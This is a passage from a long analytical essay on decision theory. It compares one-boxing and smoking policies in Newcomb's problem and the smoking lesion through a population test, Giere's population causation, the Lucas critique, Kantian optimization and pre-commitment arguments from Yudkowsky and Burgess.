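Physical possibility can't be the whole explanation, since cutting the link between the lesion and the brain changes the story too. Leong thinks we tolerate this change because we see the parts as having purposes. The brain's job is to make decisions and the predictor's is to predict them, so if either stops doing its job, the problem seems broken. The lesion has two jobs, influencing behavior and causing cancer. If it stops influencing behavior, it can still cause cancer, so the problem still seems the same. Leong concludes that these counterfactuals depend partly on the physical situation and partly on social and linguistic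 conventions.

The appeal to convention is a weak point if we want the counterfactuals to guide a choice. Someone could reasonably insist that a lesion with no influence on smoking is not the smoking lesion. But we need the convention only when the correlation is perfect, because otherwise everyone could abstain without any change to the story.

Leong's distinction helps explain why the dispute about the implant was so hard to settle. According to entirelyuseless, the device might both read and write, like a brain-computer interface, and the person and the device together would have as much autonomy as an ordinary human being. If the device is part of what makes the decision, we can't easily imagine a different decision with the same dial. In this respect the device is more like the chooser's brain in Newcomb's problem than like the lesion. But even if the dial and the decision are tightly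 connected, lessons in abstinence might change both or neither.

### Who counts as everyone

On the widest reading, "everyone" includes people who will never see the boxes and people who have no wish to smoke. Including the first group only makes the average difference per person smaller. If 10,000 people in a population of a million face the boxes, universal one-boxing is better by $9,790 per person instead of $979,000.

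Including people with different tastes can reverse the result that universal smoking is better. Yudkowsky and Soares specify that the lesion determines whether an agent likes smoking, which could mean that nobody else likes it. Suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to each of the 2,000 people with the lesion, and that the other 8,000 would each pay $300 to avoid it. Universal smoking then produces $2 million of pleasure and $2.4 million of discomfort, so universal abstention is better by $40 per person, even though smoking doesn't affect anyone's health. If we count only the people who enjoy smoking, universal smoking is again better, by $1,000 each. This is a reason to count only people who face the problem with the payoffs the story describes.

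Sjölander deals with variation by letting people act differently. Under what the paper calls personal decision theory, each agent maximizes her own expected payoff, based on what each act would do for her in particular. If 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off abstaining, requiring the same act from everyone suits at most 60% of them. Personal decision theory suits them all if they know how each act would affect them. It has no such advantage in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends two-boxing to everyone, as CDT does.

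In Newcomb's problem, the choice of group can matter even if everyone has the same payoffs. Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into categories by facts such as birthplace and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then bases its predictions on how often people in each category one-box. In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% one-box, and 20% are in one where 55% do. His predictor makes some predictions at random to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume instead that it always predicts a person will do what most people in her category do.

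If all 10,000 people become one-boxers before the predictor collects its figures, it fills every box and each person gets $1,000,000. If they all become two-boxers by then, it fills none and each person gets $1,000.

The followers of a particular decision rule make up a tenth of each category, 1,000 in all, and have always taken both boxes. If only they switch to one-boxing, the share of one-boxers rises from 5% to 15% in the large category and from 55% to 65% in the small one, and no prediction changes. Of these followers, only the 200 in the small category have their boxes filled either way, so the group averages $200,000 if it one-boxes and $201,000 if it two-boxes. Two-boxing is therefore the better policy for this group, whereas one-boxing is better when everyone switches, even though the predictor, the payoffs and the timing are the same.

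A predictor that models each person separately would avoid this conflict, because it would respond to a new policy in a group of any size. If the predictor uses categories, we have to decide which group to count. The test as defined counts everyone who faces the problem. A follower of the rule might ask why she should care what would happen if the other 9,000 people changed too, since their reasons for choosing have little to do with hers.

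### Followers of a single rule

If we count only people who share a decision rule, the smoking lesion itself starts to look incoherent. Suppose that 1,000 people follow EDT and have the same beliefs and values, and that 20% of them have the lesion. Because they share all this, either they all smoke or they all abstain, and 200 have the lesion in either case. Smoking therefore cannot be correlated with the lesion among them. A follower who knows this has no reason to treat her own smoking as bad news, so smoking is $1,000 better by EDT's formula.

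A commenter on LessWrong posed a dilemma. If the agents always do what EDT recommends, the correlation doesn't hold for them. If they do so only some of the time and the lesion influences them the rest of the time, their decision theory doesn't control whether they smoke, and the story wrongly presents smoking as their decision. Sjölander reaches a similar conclusion from the equations. An EDT or CDT agent's decision theory and model of the world completely determine her act. If everyone were such an agent, and the lesion affected neither their theories nor their models, it would have no effect on smoking. The correlation in the story requires some people who follow neither theory.

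The assumption that the followers have the same values matters because, if the lesion gives some of them a love of smoking, the same rule can lead them to act differently. Smoking will then be correlated with the lesion in the whole group. But each follower can compare herself with others who have the same desires. That comparison brings back the tickle defence, which assumes that people know what they want.

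If all the followers abstain, there is also no data on how common the lesion is among smokers like them. A follower could use figures from the wider population, but there smoking and the lesion are correlated again. Under EDT, she should use the probability of the lesion given her act, but the theory doesn't specify whose records to base it on.

When everyone chooses alike, the correlation disappears from Newcomb's problem as well as from the smoking lesion. Suppose that all 1,000 followers one-box and the predictor fills 990 of their boxes. A machine that filled 99% of boxes at random would do about as well with this group, so here too we can't tell from the track record what would have happened if they had all two-boxed. Neal says that perfectly rational participants would all choose alike, which would make the predictor's task trivial, so he requires a valid Newcomb problem to include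 some people who make each choice.

A defender of the usual evidential reasoning can reply that nobody follows a rule perfectly. A lesion could therefore influence what people do through their psychology, even if their official theory rules this out. Neal supports the premise of this reply in his answer to Eells, who had argued that a common cause could affect a rational person's beliefs and desires but not her choice of decision rule. Neal says Eells's claim requires that people make no mistakes, not just that they try to be rational. The long debate over Newcomb's problem shows that, whichever side is right, many people make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them for decades.

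Even occasional lapses could bring back a strong correlation. Suppose the 1,000 followers intend to abstain, but 10% of those with the lesion lapse and smoke, compared with 1% of those without it. Then 20 of the smokers have the lesion and 8 don't, so 71% of smokers have it, compared with 19% of the 972 abstainers. An agent who based her probabilities on this group would again conclude that she should abstain.

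The smokers in this group, however, failed to do what they intended. A follower who thinks carefully, concludes that her rule recommends smoking and smokes for that reason is acting as she intended. If all 1,000 followers reached her conclusion, 200 of them would still have the lesion.

She might still wonder whether the lesion had affected her thinking. In the 2009 discussion, the commenter who defended the parallel with Newcomb's problem imagined someone reasoning that his cancer was already determined, so he might as well enjoy a cigarette, and then suspecting that the gene had caused him to think this. If people with the lesion find that argument more convincing than other people do, being convinced by it is evidence of having the lesion. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people without the lesion are convinced too.

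## Causes defined by comparing whole populations

The population test compares the same kind of imaginary populations that philosophers of science had already used to define what it means for one thing to cause another in a population. If the test applies that definition, we have a reason for what it holds fixed that doesn't depend on our intuitions about boxes and lesions. That would make the test look less like something made up to justify one-boxing and smoking.

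### Giere's definition

The philosopher Ronald Giere developed the definition around 1980, mainly with medical research in mind. Mayo's *Understanding Frequency-Dependent Causation* (1986) gives a version that covers both quantities, such as income, and yes-or-no outcomes, such as cancer. C is a positive causal factor for E in a population when the average of E would be higher if every member had C than if none did. C is a negative causal factor when the average would be lower, and causally irrelevant when it would be the same.

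Weber and De Vreese (2017), in *Comparative Causation at Multiple Levels and Across Scientific Disciplines*, explain how to construct the two imaginary populations. We start from the actual population and give C to everyone who lacks it, then start again and remove C from everyone who has it. To find out whether smoking causes lung cancer in Belgium, we compare a Belgium where everyone has to smoke with one where nobody may. A policy-maker could in principle create either, so the definition is useful for deciding on policies.

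The definition excludes backtracking. In one of Weber and De Vreese's examples, sheep are black if and only if they have two copies of a certain recessive gene. Dyeing every sheep black would not give any of them the gene, so the gene causes black wool but not the reverse. Getting everyone to abstain from smoking is like dyeing the sheep, because it changes an effect of the lesion without changing the lesion. In our population of 10,000 there are 2,060 cases of cancer either way, so abstaining is causally irrelevant to cancer.

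In Newcomb's problem, whether C is a positive causal factor for income depends on what we take C to be. If C is a policy of one-boxing that people hold before the predictor examines them, average income is $990,000 when everyone has it and $11,000 when nobody does, so the policy is a positive causal factor. If C is the act of taking one box, it does not change what is in the boxes and costs each person $1,000, so the act is a negative causal factor. These results are consistent because someone can have the policy without performing the act, or perform the act after deciding to one-box only once the predictor has examined them.

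If we take early policies as causes and payoffs as effects, the population test and Giere's definition make the same comparison. W is the average of E, and the better policy is the one that is a positive causal factor for how well people do. Intervening early on policies would change the share of full boxes but not the share of lesions, which gives us a reason to let the first vary and keep the second fixed. But the definition applies equally well to acts, so a two-boxer can use it too.

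Defining causes by comparing whole populations makes every causal claim relative to a population. Weber and De Vreese mention aflatoxin B1, which causes liver cancer in rats and humans but not in mice. Similarly, a policy of one-boxing could be a positive causal factor for income in a town whose predictor studies how people reason, but not in a town whose predictor looks only at their birthplaces.

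### Causes that work only while they are rare

Elliott Sober objected in 1982 that Giere's definition fails when a cause's effect depends on how many individuals have the cause. His example, which Mayo quotes, is a butterfly species related to the monarch. Blue jays avoid monarchs because they taste bad. The related species tastes good, but some of its members look like monarchs, so the jays tend to avoid them too. While these mimics are rare, they have 10 offspring each and the other members of their species have 5. If the mimics became common, they would also have only 5.

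Natural selection favors the mimics while they are rare, so mimicry seems to cause them to have more offspring. But the average number of offspring is 5 whether every butterfly is a mimic or none is, so mimicry is causally irrelevant by Giere's definition.

A Newcomb problem of this kind is easy to construct. Suppose a perfect predictor fills the boxes of the people it expects to one-box, but only if they are a minority. A lone one-boxer in a town of two-boxers gets $1,000,000, while her neighbors get $1,000 each. If everyone one-boxes, they all get nothing, which is $1,000 less than each would get if everyone two-boxed. The population test therefore favors two-boxing, even though the lone one-boxer gets her million because of her policy.

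Collier (1983), in *Frequency-Dependent Causation*, defended Giere. According to Mayo, Collier discussed a baseball game at which anyone who stands up gets a better view, but nobody does if everyone stands. He concluded that standing causes a better view only in smaller populations, such as the people in the back row. Mayo objects that we would then have to give up many causal claims about the populations for which we normally make them.

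Giere himself suggested in 1984 that we compare what would happen if every member of a small subgroup had the factor with what would happen if none did. The subgroup has to be small enough that the factor stays about as common in the whole population. Mayo replies that a small subgroup may respond differently from the population as a whole. The rarer the factor, the smaller the subgroup has to be. If 1,000 butterflies out of 10,000 are mimics, a subgroup of 2,000 is too large, because making all of them mimics would raise the share of mimics from 10% to at least 20%.

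Mayo keeps Giere's original definition but describes the cause as being a mimic *while mimics are rare*. The butterflies can't all have this property at once, but each could have it in turn. We imagine each butterfly as one of a minority of mimics, average its offspring over the different ways of choosing the other mimics, and then average over all the butterflies. The average is 10 offspring, compared with 5 for butterflies without the property.

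She illustrates this with a laboratory example of 500 mice in 20 cages of 25. A mouse becomes stressed, and its blood pressure rises, if researchers take it out after at least 13 others have left its cage. Only 12 mice per cage, or 240 altogether, can be stressed in one round, but over many rounds every mouse can occupy each of the last 12 places in the order of removal. Researchers who compared all the mice inside their cages with all the mice outside would miss the effect.

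This may save Giere's definition, but it doesn't help the population test. Suppose the predictor rewards one-boxers only when they are a minority, and each person takes a turn as one of a few one-boxers. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, yet if everyone in a town one-boxed, they would all get nothing. Averaging over turns is different from working out what would happen if everyone changed policy, and in this case the two methods give conflicting answers.

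Sober (1985) maintained the objection against Collier and Giere in *What would happen if everyone did it*, and Eells and Sober (1987) replied to Mayo in *Old problems for a new theory*.

### When one person's policy affects another's box

The ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion avoid Sober's objection because they satisfy an assumption that statisticians call *no interference*, which means that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. A unit may be a person, a mouse or a field. Painkiller trials usually satisfy the assumption, but vaccine trials often don't, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect other people. Mayo's mice violate it, since removing one mouse affects the blood pressure of those still in the cage.

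To see why this matters for the population test, let Y(a, b) be a person's expected payoff if she follows policy *a* and everyone else follows policy *b*. Write 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. If everyone changes from two-boxing to one-boxing, her payoff changes by

Y(1, 1) − Y(2, 2) = [Y(1, 2) − Y(2, 2)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 2)]

The first bracket is the effect of her own change while the others still two-box. The second is the additional effect on her when the others change too. If there is no interference, the second bracket is zero, and whatever is better for everyone together is also better, on average, for each person separately.

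The table applies this to three predictors, all of which can account for early changes of policy. The first is 99% accurate. The second fills every box if it expects most people to one-box, and otherwise fills none. The third is the one that rewards one-boxers only while they are a minority. For comparison, the last row gives the effect of abstaining in the smoking lesion.

| | Effect of her own change | Effect of everyone else's change | Total per person |
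|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that models each person | +$979,000 | $0 | +$979,000 |
| Predictor that follows the majority | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$999,000 |
| Predictor that rewards a minority | +$999,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| Smoking lesion, changing to abstaining | −$1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |

With the predictor that follows the majority, the population test favors one-boxing even more strongly than in the standard problem. But each person's benefit comes entirely from other people's choices. Someone who switches to one-boxing alone loses $1,000, however early she does it. So one-boxing raises income when the whole town adopts it, but not when one person does.

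A predictor could violate the assumption in less artificial ways. It might have only enough money to fill 1,000 boxes, so that each additional one-boxer reduces the others' chances of getting a full box. Or it might use the choices of the people who go first to predict the rest. Before we can apply the test's result to individuals, we need to know that each person's policy affects only their own box.

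### Causes in a population and causes of one outcome

Even without interference, a causal claim that is true of a population may not be true of a particular member. In *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, a pair of papers by Sober and Papineau, Sober distinguishes two concepts of cause. *Property causation* is a relation between traits in a population, as when smoking causes heart attacks among American adults. *Token causation* is a relation between particular events, as when Harry's smoking causes Harry's heart attack.

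For property causation, Sober requires the cause to raise the probability of the effect in all circumstances:

Pr(E | C & Bᵢ) > Pr(E | not-C & Bᵢ) for every Bᵢ

Each Bᵢ is a complete combination of the other relevant factors, such as diet and exercise. This definition is stricter than Giere's, which only compares averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* presents John Dupré's objection that we would still say smoking causes lung cancer even if a very rare gene made smoking protect its carriers from the disease. Dupré prefers to average over circumstances, and the encyclopedia describes the dispute as mostly about how to use the word "cause".

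The population test also uses averages, which can hide opposite effects. Kaufman and Poole (2000), in *Looking Back on "Causal Thinking in the Health Sciences"*, point out that an average effect of zero may mean that a factor affects no one, or that it causes as many cases as it prevents. If abstaining saved 100 people in our town and killed 100 others, there would still be 2,060 cases of cancer. Someone who knew which group she was in would have good reason to ignore the average. We know from the story, not from the totals, that nobody in the smoking lesion is in either group.

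Sober argues that neither kind of causation guarantees the other. Smoking might cause Harry's heart attack even if it protects other people. Or it might raise everyone's risk, including Harry's, while something else caused his heart attack. A factor can even cause an outcome that it made less likely. In one of Sober's examples, a squirrel kicks a golf ball that is rolling towards the hole, and the ball bounces off several obstacles and drops in. Papineau thinks we can define single-case causation with probabilities too, by asking whether Harry's smoking raised his chance of a heart attack in his own circumstances. But he agrees that we can't infer the answer from a claim about the whole population.

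A woman becomes a one-boxer before the prediction, while everyone else in town remains a two-boxer, and she finds a million dollars in the box. If the predictor models each person, her policy raised her chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, so it very probably caused her to get the million. If all 10,000 people in town one-box, the predictor fills 9,900 boxes, but it would have filled only 100 if they had all two-boxed. So at least 9,800 people got the million because of their policy, and up to 100 would have found a full box anyway.

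If she faces the predictor that follows the majority, she finds nothing, even though universal one-boxing would have made her rich.

### Relations that fail under a new policy

Giere's definition requires us to know what would happen if everyone had the same policy, but the available records usually come from a population where people behave differently from one another. Economists have a similar problem when they use past data to predict the effects of a new policy. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the standard method was unsound. Forecasters estimated how households and firms had responded to past events, and assumed that they would respond the same way under a different policy. But people's responses depend on their expectations, which depend on the policy, so a relation observed under one policy may fail under another. This argument is known as the Lucas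 critique.

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his model, producers notice that their own prices have risen but can't tell how much of the rise is general. They mistake part of an unexpected general rise for greater demand for their own goods, and produce more. Roughly,

output above trend = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

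Suppose that *k* is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output 1% above its trend. If the government makes 4% inflation the norm, people come to expect it and output returns to its trend, even though records from the earlier period would suggest that the government can raise output with inflation whenever it likes.

The error can be large. Lucas estimated that introducing an investment tax credit could raise the capital firms want about seven times as much if such credits were frequent and always brief as it would if the credit were rare and permanent. Firms hurry to invest while a brief credit lasts. The government takes the same action in both cases, but the effect depends on the policy firms think it is following.

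For the reason given in the critique, the low cancer rate among abstainers in a mixed population is a poor guide to what the rate would be if everyone abstained. The same reasoning applies equally to the predictor's 99% record, so the critique doesn't favor one-boxing on its own. The record would still hold after people changed their choices if the predictor responds to their policies, as the public responds to the government's policy in Lucas's model.

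Lucas also distinguished two ways of changing policy. If a government makes a series of unannounced decisions, people discover the pattern only gradually, and economists can't predict how they will respond in the meantime. If it announces a rule that people understand, economists have some hope of predicting the result. Lucas therefore thought economists should compare rules. The population test similarly compares policies that the predictor can take into account, and leaves out late conversions that nobody foresaw.

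Comparing rules also has problems. *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, a 1984 working paper, reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the method favored by Lucas and Thomas Sargent was itself open to the Lucas critique. QuantEcon's *A Peculiar Definition of Bounded Rationality* describes an inconsistency in the usual way of evaluating a reform. Economists compare an economy under the old rule with one under the new rule, and in each they assume that people are certain the rule will never change. They then use the comparison to predict what happens when the government changes the rule.

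The population test has a similar gap. It compares a town of established one-boxers with a town of established two-boxers, but doesn't show how a town gets from one policy to the other. Kocherlakota (2018), in *Practical Policy Evaluation*, adds that few policy-makers ever have to choose between whole rules. Someone facing the boxes doesn't have to make that kind of choice either.

### A public that predicts its government

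*An economic Newcomb problem* (Broome, 1989) argues that economics based on the theory of *rational expectations* supplies a practical example of Newcomb's problem. The Minneapolis Fed's *Monetary policy cannot systematically stimulate the economy to lower unemployment rates* explains that the theory assumes people use the information they have about the future, including government policy, and try not to repeat their mistakes. In Broome's example, the government is the chooser and the public is the predictor. After people have formed their expectations, the government must decide whether to expand the money supply.

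| | Public expects restraint | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government shows restraint | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
| Government expands the money supply | Higher employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

Whatever the public expects, the government does better by expanding, just as a chooser always does better by taking both boxes. But if the public predicts correctly, expansion leads to inflation, while restraint, which corresponds to one-boxing, leads to the better outcome of no change.

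The accuracy the public needs depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst, and the public is right with probability *p* whatever the government does. By EDT's formula, restraint is then worth 2*p* and expansion 3 − 2*p*, so restraint is better if *p* is above 75%. This threshold is far higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem, where the prize is a thousand times the small gain.

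To apply Giere's definition, we can imagine many governments in this position. If they all adopt restraint before the public forms its expectations, and the public recognizes this, they get the second-best outcome. If they all adopt expansion, they get the third best. An early policy of restraint is therefore a positive causal factor for a good outcome, so a government that follows CDT would welcome a law that bound it to restraint in advance, just as a follower of CDT welcomes an early commitment to one-box.

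Real governments also have a reason for restraint that the person in front of the boxes lacks. Expanding the money supply this year makes the public more likely to expect expansion next year, and CDT takes this ordinary causal effect into account. Broome's case is a Newcomb problem only if we set such effects aside, as we usually do with the boxes.

### The cheque in the envelope

In *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, J. Dmitri Gallow describes a version in which the chooser already has the prize. An evil genius has given a man a sealed envelope containing a cheque and now asks him for £1,000. The man keeps the cheque whether or not he pays. Several years ago, the genius scanned the man's brain to predict whether he would pay. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if the genius predicted he would pay, and for £1,000 if not. Such predictions are right 60% of the time.

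If the scan detects people's policies, they end up with £599,400 on average if everyone has a policy of paying beforehand, and £400,600 if everyone has a policy of refusing. The policy of paying is therefore a positive causal factor for wealth, raising the average by £198,800. But whatever is written on the man's cheque, handing over £1,000 now makes him £1,000 poorer. A causal decision theorist can accept both claims and advise him to keep his money. Gallow points out that this advice doesn't depend on whether his choice was predictable, although an evidential decision theorist's advice does.

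One way to argue that the two claims must be true or false together is to change the theory of causation. Gallow describes a view, defended by Huw Price and Yang Liu, on which facts about causes depend on facts about rational choice. On this view, if paying is a rational way to get the larger cheque, then it counts as causing the genius to have written it years ago. But then we couldn't use Giere's definition to find out whether paying is rational, because we would already need to know that to work out what paying causes. On the ordinary view of causation, we can establish what the policy causes without first knowing what is rational, but the man with the envelope can no longer choose which policy the genius found in the scan.

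## From everyone's policy to one person's choice

The population test compares what happens to thousands of people, but the person in front of the boxes controls only what she does herself. To turn the test into advice for her, we need an argument like this:

1. People would be better off, on average, if everyone had a policy of one-boxing than if everyone had a policy of two-boxing.
2. People would be worse off, on average, if everyone had a policy of abstaining than if everyone had a policy of smoking.
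3. Each person should act on the policy that would be better if everyone had it.
4. So each person should one-box and smoke.

Premises 1 and 2 restate the earlier calculations, which favored one-boxing by $979,000 and smoking by $1,000. A two-boxer can accept both, as long as people adopt the policies before the predictor examines them. Premise 3, the universalizing premise, is much harder to accept, because it implies that the agent should be guided by a situation that she isn't in and can't bring about. Without restriction, it also leads to some silly conclusions, such as that a baker should quit because nobody would grow wheat if everyone baked bread for a living.

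### One prediction for everybody

Neal describes an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor watches a sample of people from the same population face the boxes, then makes one prediction for everybody without examining the person who is choosing. If most of the sample takes one box, it puts $1,000,000 in every opaque box. Otherwise it leaves them all empty. Participants learn that the share of one-boxers in the population is, say, either 80% or 20%, but not which.

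The predictor must first deceive the people in its sample by convincing them that it already has these figures. If their choices don't match the figures it gave them, it tries again with new people and different figures. Once the choices and figures match, what it tells later participants is true. Someone with plenty of money who was willing to deceive the early participants could therefore stage the problem.

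Suppose two towns of 10,000 people face it, one for each possible share:

| | Town where 80% one-box | Town where 20% one-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 8,000 people, $1,000,000 each | 2,000 people, $0 each |
| Two-boxers | 2,000 people, $1,001,000 each | 8,000 people, $1,000 each |

In both towns, the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, so, as Neal points out, a one-boxer can't ask her two-boxing neighbors why they aren't rich.

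If we pool the two towns, though, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most of the one-boxers live in the rich town. EDT gives the same figures for a participant who thinks the two shares equally likely and considers herself typical. Given that she one-boxes, the probability that most people do is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

One-boxing is then worth $800,000 by EDT's formula. CDT recommends taking both boxes, as usual.

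The population test gives the same answer as EDT, as it did for the earlier predictor that follows the majority. But it is hard to see why a participant should one-box for this reason, since she would give up $1,000 without adding any money to her own box or anyone else's.

One possible reason is that two-boxing looks like free-riding, or enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. The 2,000 two-boxers in the rich town get their million because most people there are willing to leave $1,000 behind. But ordinary free-riders usually leave others a little worse off, as when one household refuses to help pay for a shared well and its neighbors have to pay more. In the impersonal problem, the predictor has finished sampling before the participant chooses, so her two-boxing leaves nobody worse off. The complaint has more force against people in the sample, but even they affect the prediction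 only if the rest of the sample is evenly split.

### Embezzlers and voters

Neal thinks that two familiar problems in which people ask "what if everyone did that?" are closer to the impersonal Newcomb problem than to the standard one. The first is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his version, Alice and Sue are embezzling from their employer, and each has authorized a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Before they flee the country, each finds that she can replace the payment she authorized with one of $1,000 to herself. They care only about their own money and will never meet again. Each gets $1,000 more by switching, whatever the other does. But if both switch, each gets only $1,000, instead of the $1,000,000 she would get if neither did.

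David Lewis argued in 1979 that each player in such a dilemma faces a Newcomb problem, with the other player's choice serving as the prediction. EDT tells Alice to cooperate, by leaving the payment alone, if Sue is more than 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate given that Alice does than given that she doesn't. Neal calculates that, if Alice initially thinks Sue is equally likely to cooperate or not, this condition holds unless Alice already knows as much as she would from seeing about 1,000 similar people choose.

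He objects that nobody has made a prediction about Alice in particular. Sue's choice is equally good evidence about any other embezzler of the same type. If we pair embezzlers from one population at random, those who cooperate end up $1,000 poorer, on average, than those who defect.

Cooperators can earn more on average than defectors if people are paired within groups that cooperate at different rates. Suppose that 80% of one group cooperate and 20% of another, equally large group do. Cooperators then average $680,000 and defectors $321,000. But within each group defectors still average $1,000 more, and Alice can't move to the better group by cooperating.

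Some people do seem to reason as if they could. Neal cites experiments by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which some players defected when they knew the other player's choice, whichever choice it was, but cooperated when they didn't know. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking", and Neal suspects that it also explains why some people take one box.

The second problem is whether to vote. Suppose a referendum passes only if more than half of eligible people vote for it. A supporter's vote will almost certainly not decide the result, but it is evidence about how many people like her will turn out. If she cares only about herself, EDT may therefore favor voting, while CDT favors staying at home if voting is any trouble. If all the supporters follow CDT, the referendum fails.

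The assumption that voters are selfish matters because altruists have an ordinary causal reason to vote, according to an argument by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan that Neal reports. In a larger electorate, a single vote is less likely to be decisive, but the result affects proportionately more people, so the vote's total expected benefit doesn't shrink. Concern for others may explain some of the appeal of asking what would happen if everyone stayed at home. The standard Newcomb problem excludes such concern by stipulating that the agent cares only about her own money.

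In another of Neal's examples, a voter is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She supports the liberal candidate. Her voting would be evidence that other conscientious people will vote too, and most of them are conservatives, so under EDT she should stay at home. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre.

The example is also awkward for the universalizing premise, because we can describe her policy in more than one way. Suppose there are 1,000 conscientious people, 300 of them liberal and 700 conservative. Her candidate gains 300 votes if all the conscientious liberals vote, but falls 400 votes behind if all the conscientious people vote. The premise doesn't specify which of these policies she would be acting on.

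### Choosing as if for everyone

Some theories of cooperation are nevertheless based on acting as one would want everyone to act. The economist John Roemer calls his version *Kantian optimization*, after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow. *Peer-to-Peer Network* (2023) contrasts it with game theory's usual approach, which looks for a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only her own action. In the simplest form of Kantian optimization, according to *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016), each player chooses what would be best for her if all the others did the same.

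Suppose that nine people fish in the same lake, and that each hour of fishing yields 90 − H fish, where H is the total number of hours they fish in a week. In the Nash equilibrium, each person fishes for 9 hours and catches 81 fish. If they all follow the Kantian rule, each fishes for 5 hours and catches 225.

The rule is much less attractive for someone who follows it alone. If the other eight continue to fish for 9 hours, she catches only 65 fish in her 5 hours. If the others all follow the rule, she can catch 625 by fishing for 25 hours. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) calls this temptation to deviate the commitment problem, and sets it aside by assuming that people can bind themselves through trust, repeated dealings or institutions. In Douglas Hofstadter's *superrationality*, each player instead assumes that the others are as rational as she is and will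 reach the same conclusion.

Both approaches therefore assume some link between one person's choice and everyone else's. The impersonal Newcomb problem has no such link. Its participants haven't made an agreement, and four in five of them may choose one way while the rest choose the other.

Universalizing also doesn't settle when people are supposed to choose. A Kantian standing in front of the boxes might ask what she would want everyone in her position to do now. As with any change made after the prediction, the answer is to take both. She gets a different answer only if she asks what policy she would have wanted everyone to have before the prediction. So the case for one-boxing depends on choosing before the prediction rather than on choosing for everyone.

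A defender of the population test could restrict the universalizing premise to problems in which nobody's policy affects anyone else's payoff. This restriction seems reasonable, since it excludes the impersonal problem and keeps both original ones. But then the other people in the town make no difference to the agent, and we can run the test on her alone.

### Binding one person in advance

The one-person test is whether the agent would gain by binding herself to a policy before the predictor examines her, or before the lesion has done its damage. A causal theorist would bind herself to one-box but not to abstain. Committing to one-box raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000, and costs her the $1,000 in the other box, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to make that commitment. She would want at least $1,000 to commit to abstaining.

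These differences match the population test's. But in the impersonal problem, committing early to one-boxing costs her $1,000 unless her choice happens to tip the sample. The one-person test therefore recommends two-boxing there, and so avoids the population test's worst result.

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the argument from the two commitments to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) and also cite Burgess's *The Newcomb Problem* (2004). Yudkowsky offers the argument as an answer to Nozick, who in his original paper challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from medical cases like the smoking lesion, where they too would take the small gain. Nozick preferred two boxes, but he added that one-boxers' failure to find a difference wouldn't settle the matter, because two-boxers would still have to explain why one case seems so much clearer than the other.

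Yudkowsky invented a problem called Newcomb's Soda to show that the same thing can happen to an evidential theorist. Volunteers in a trial each drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One soda causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns the drinker $1,000,000, while the other causes an unconscious desire for vanilla and earns nothing. The volunteers then choose an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda.

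At the time of choice, chocolate is worth $900,000 by EDT's formula and vanilla only $101,000. But before the sodas are assigned, an evidential agent would commit to eating vanilla for the extra $1,000, because that commitment is no evidence about which soda she will get. She wants to prevent her later self from following EDT, just as a causal agent facing Newcomb's problem wants to prevent her later self from following CDT. EDT and CDT agree on which commitments to make before the hidden state is settled.

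This agreement may not extend to the smoking lesion. The sodas are randomly assigned after the commitment, but the agent may already have the lesion when she considers committing. If the lesion makes people more inclined to commit to smoking, an evidential agent would treat her own commitment as evidence that she has it.

Yudkowsky also tried both problems on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three chose one box, and all three settled on vanilla, although one had first said chocolate. Four people are too few to show much, but their answers suggest that one-boxers needn't be following EDT.

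The commitments show that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ for a causal agent. It is harder to conclude that she should one-box if she made no commitment before the predictor left. Yudkowsky argues that people who decide to one-box at the last minute do as well as people who committed themselves early, so the time of the decision shouldn't matter. A causal theorist can object that only the early deciders cause their good fortune. Yudkowsky replies that an evidential theorist could make a similar excuse about the soda, by saying that early and late decisions carry different news. If only outcomes matter, we should reject both excuses.

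That argument assumes the predictor foresees late decisions as reliably as early ones. The assumption fails when nothing about the agent foreshadowed a change of mind. Even when it holds, the causal theorist can reply that the argument compares different people, some with full boxes and some with empty ones. She wants to compare the two things she herself could do with the box in front of her.

### Burgess's two stages

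Burgess accepts the advantage of an early commitment but still recommends two-boxing. He divides the problem into two stages. In the first, before the predictor has gathered the information it will use, the agent can influence the prediction and should commit herself to one-boxing. In the second, she can't influence it, and the rational choice is to take both boxes.

His case for two-boxing rests on the evidence an agent has while she is still deliberating. The high expected payoff of one-boxing depends on evidence that she would have only if she one-boxed, and that evidence is hypothetical until she acts. On her actual evidence, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, as the dominance argument implies.

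Someone who accepts this advice in the first stage may have trouble following it. She wants to commit to taking only one box, but she also expects to have good reason to take both once the predictor has made its prediction. If the predictor notices that expectation, it will leave that one box empty.

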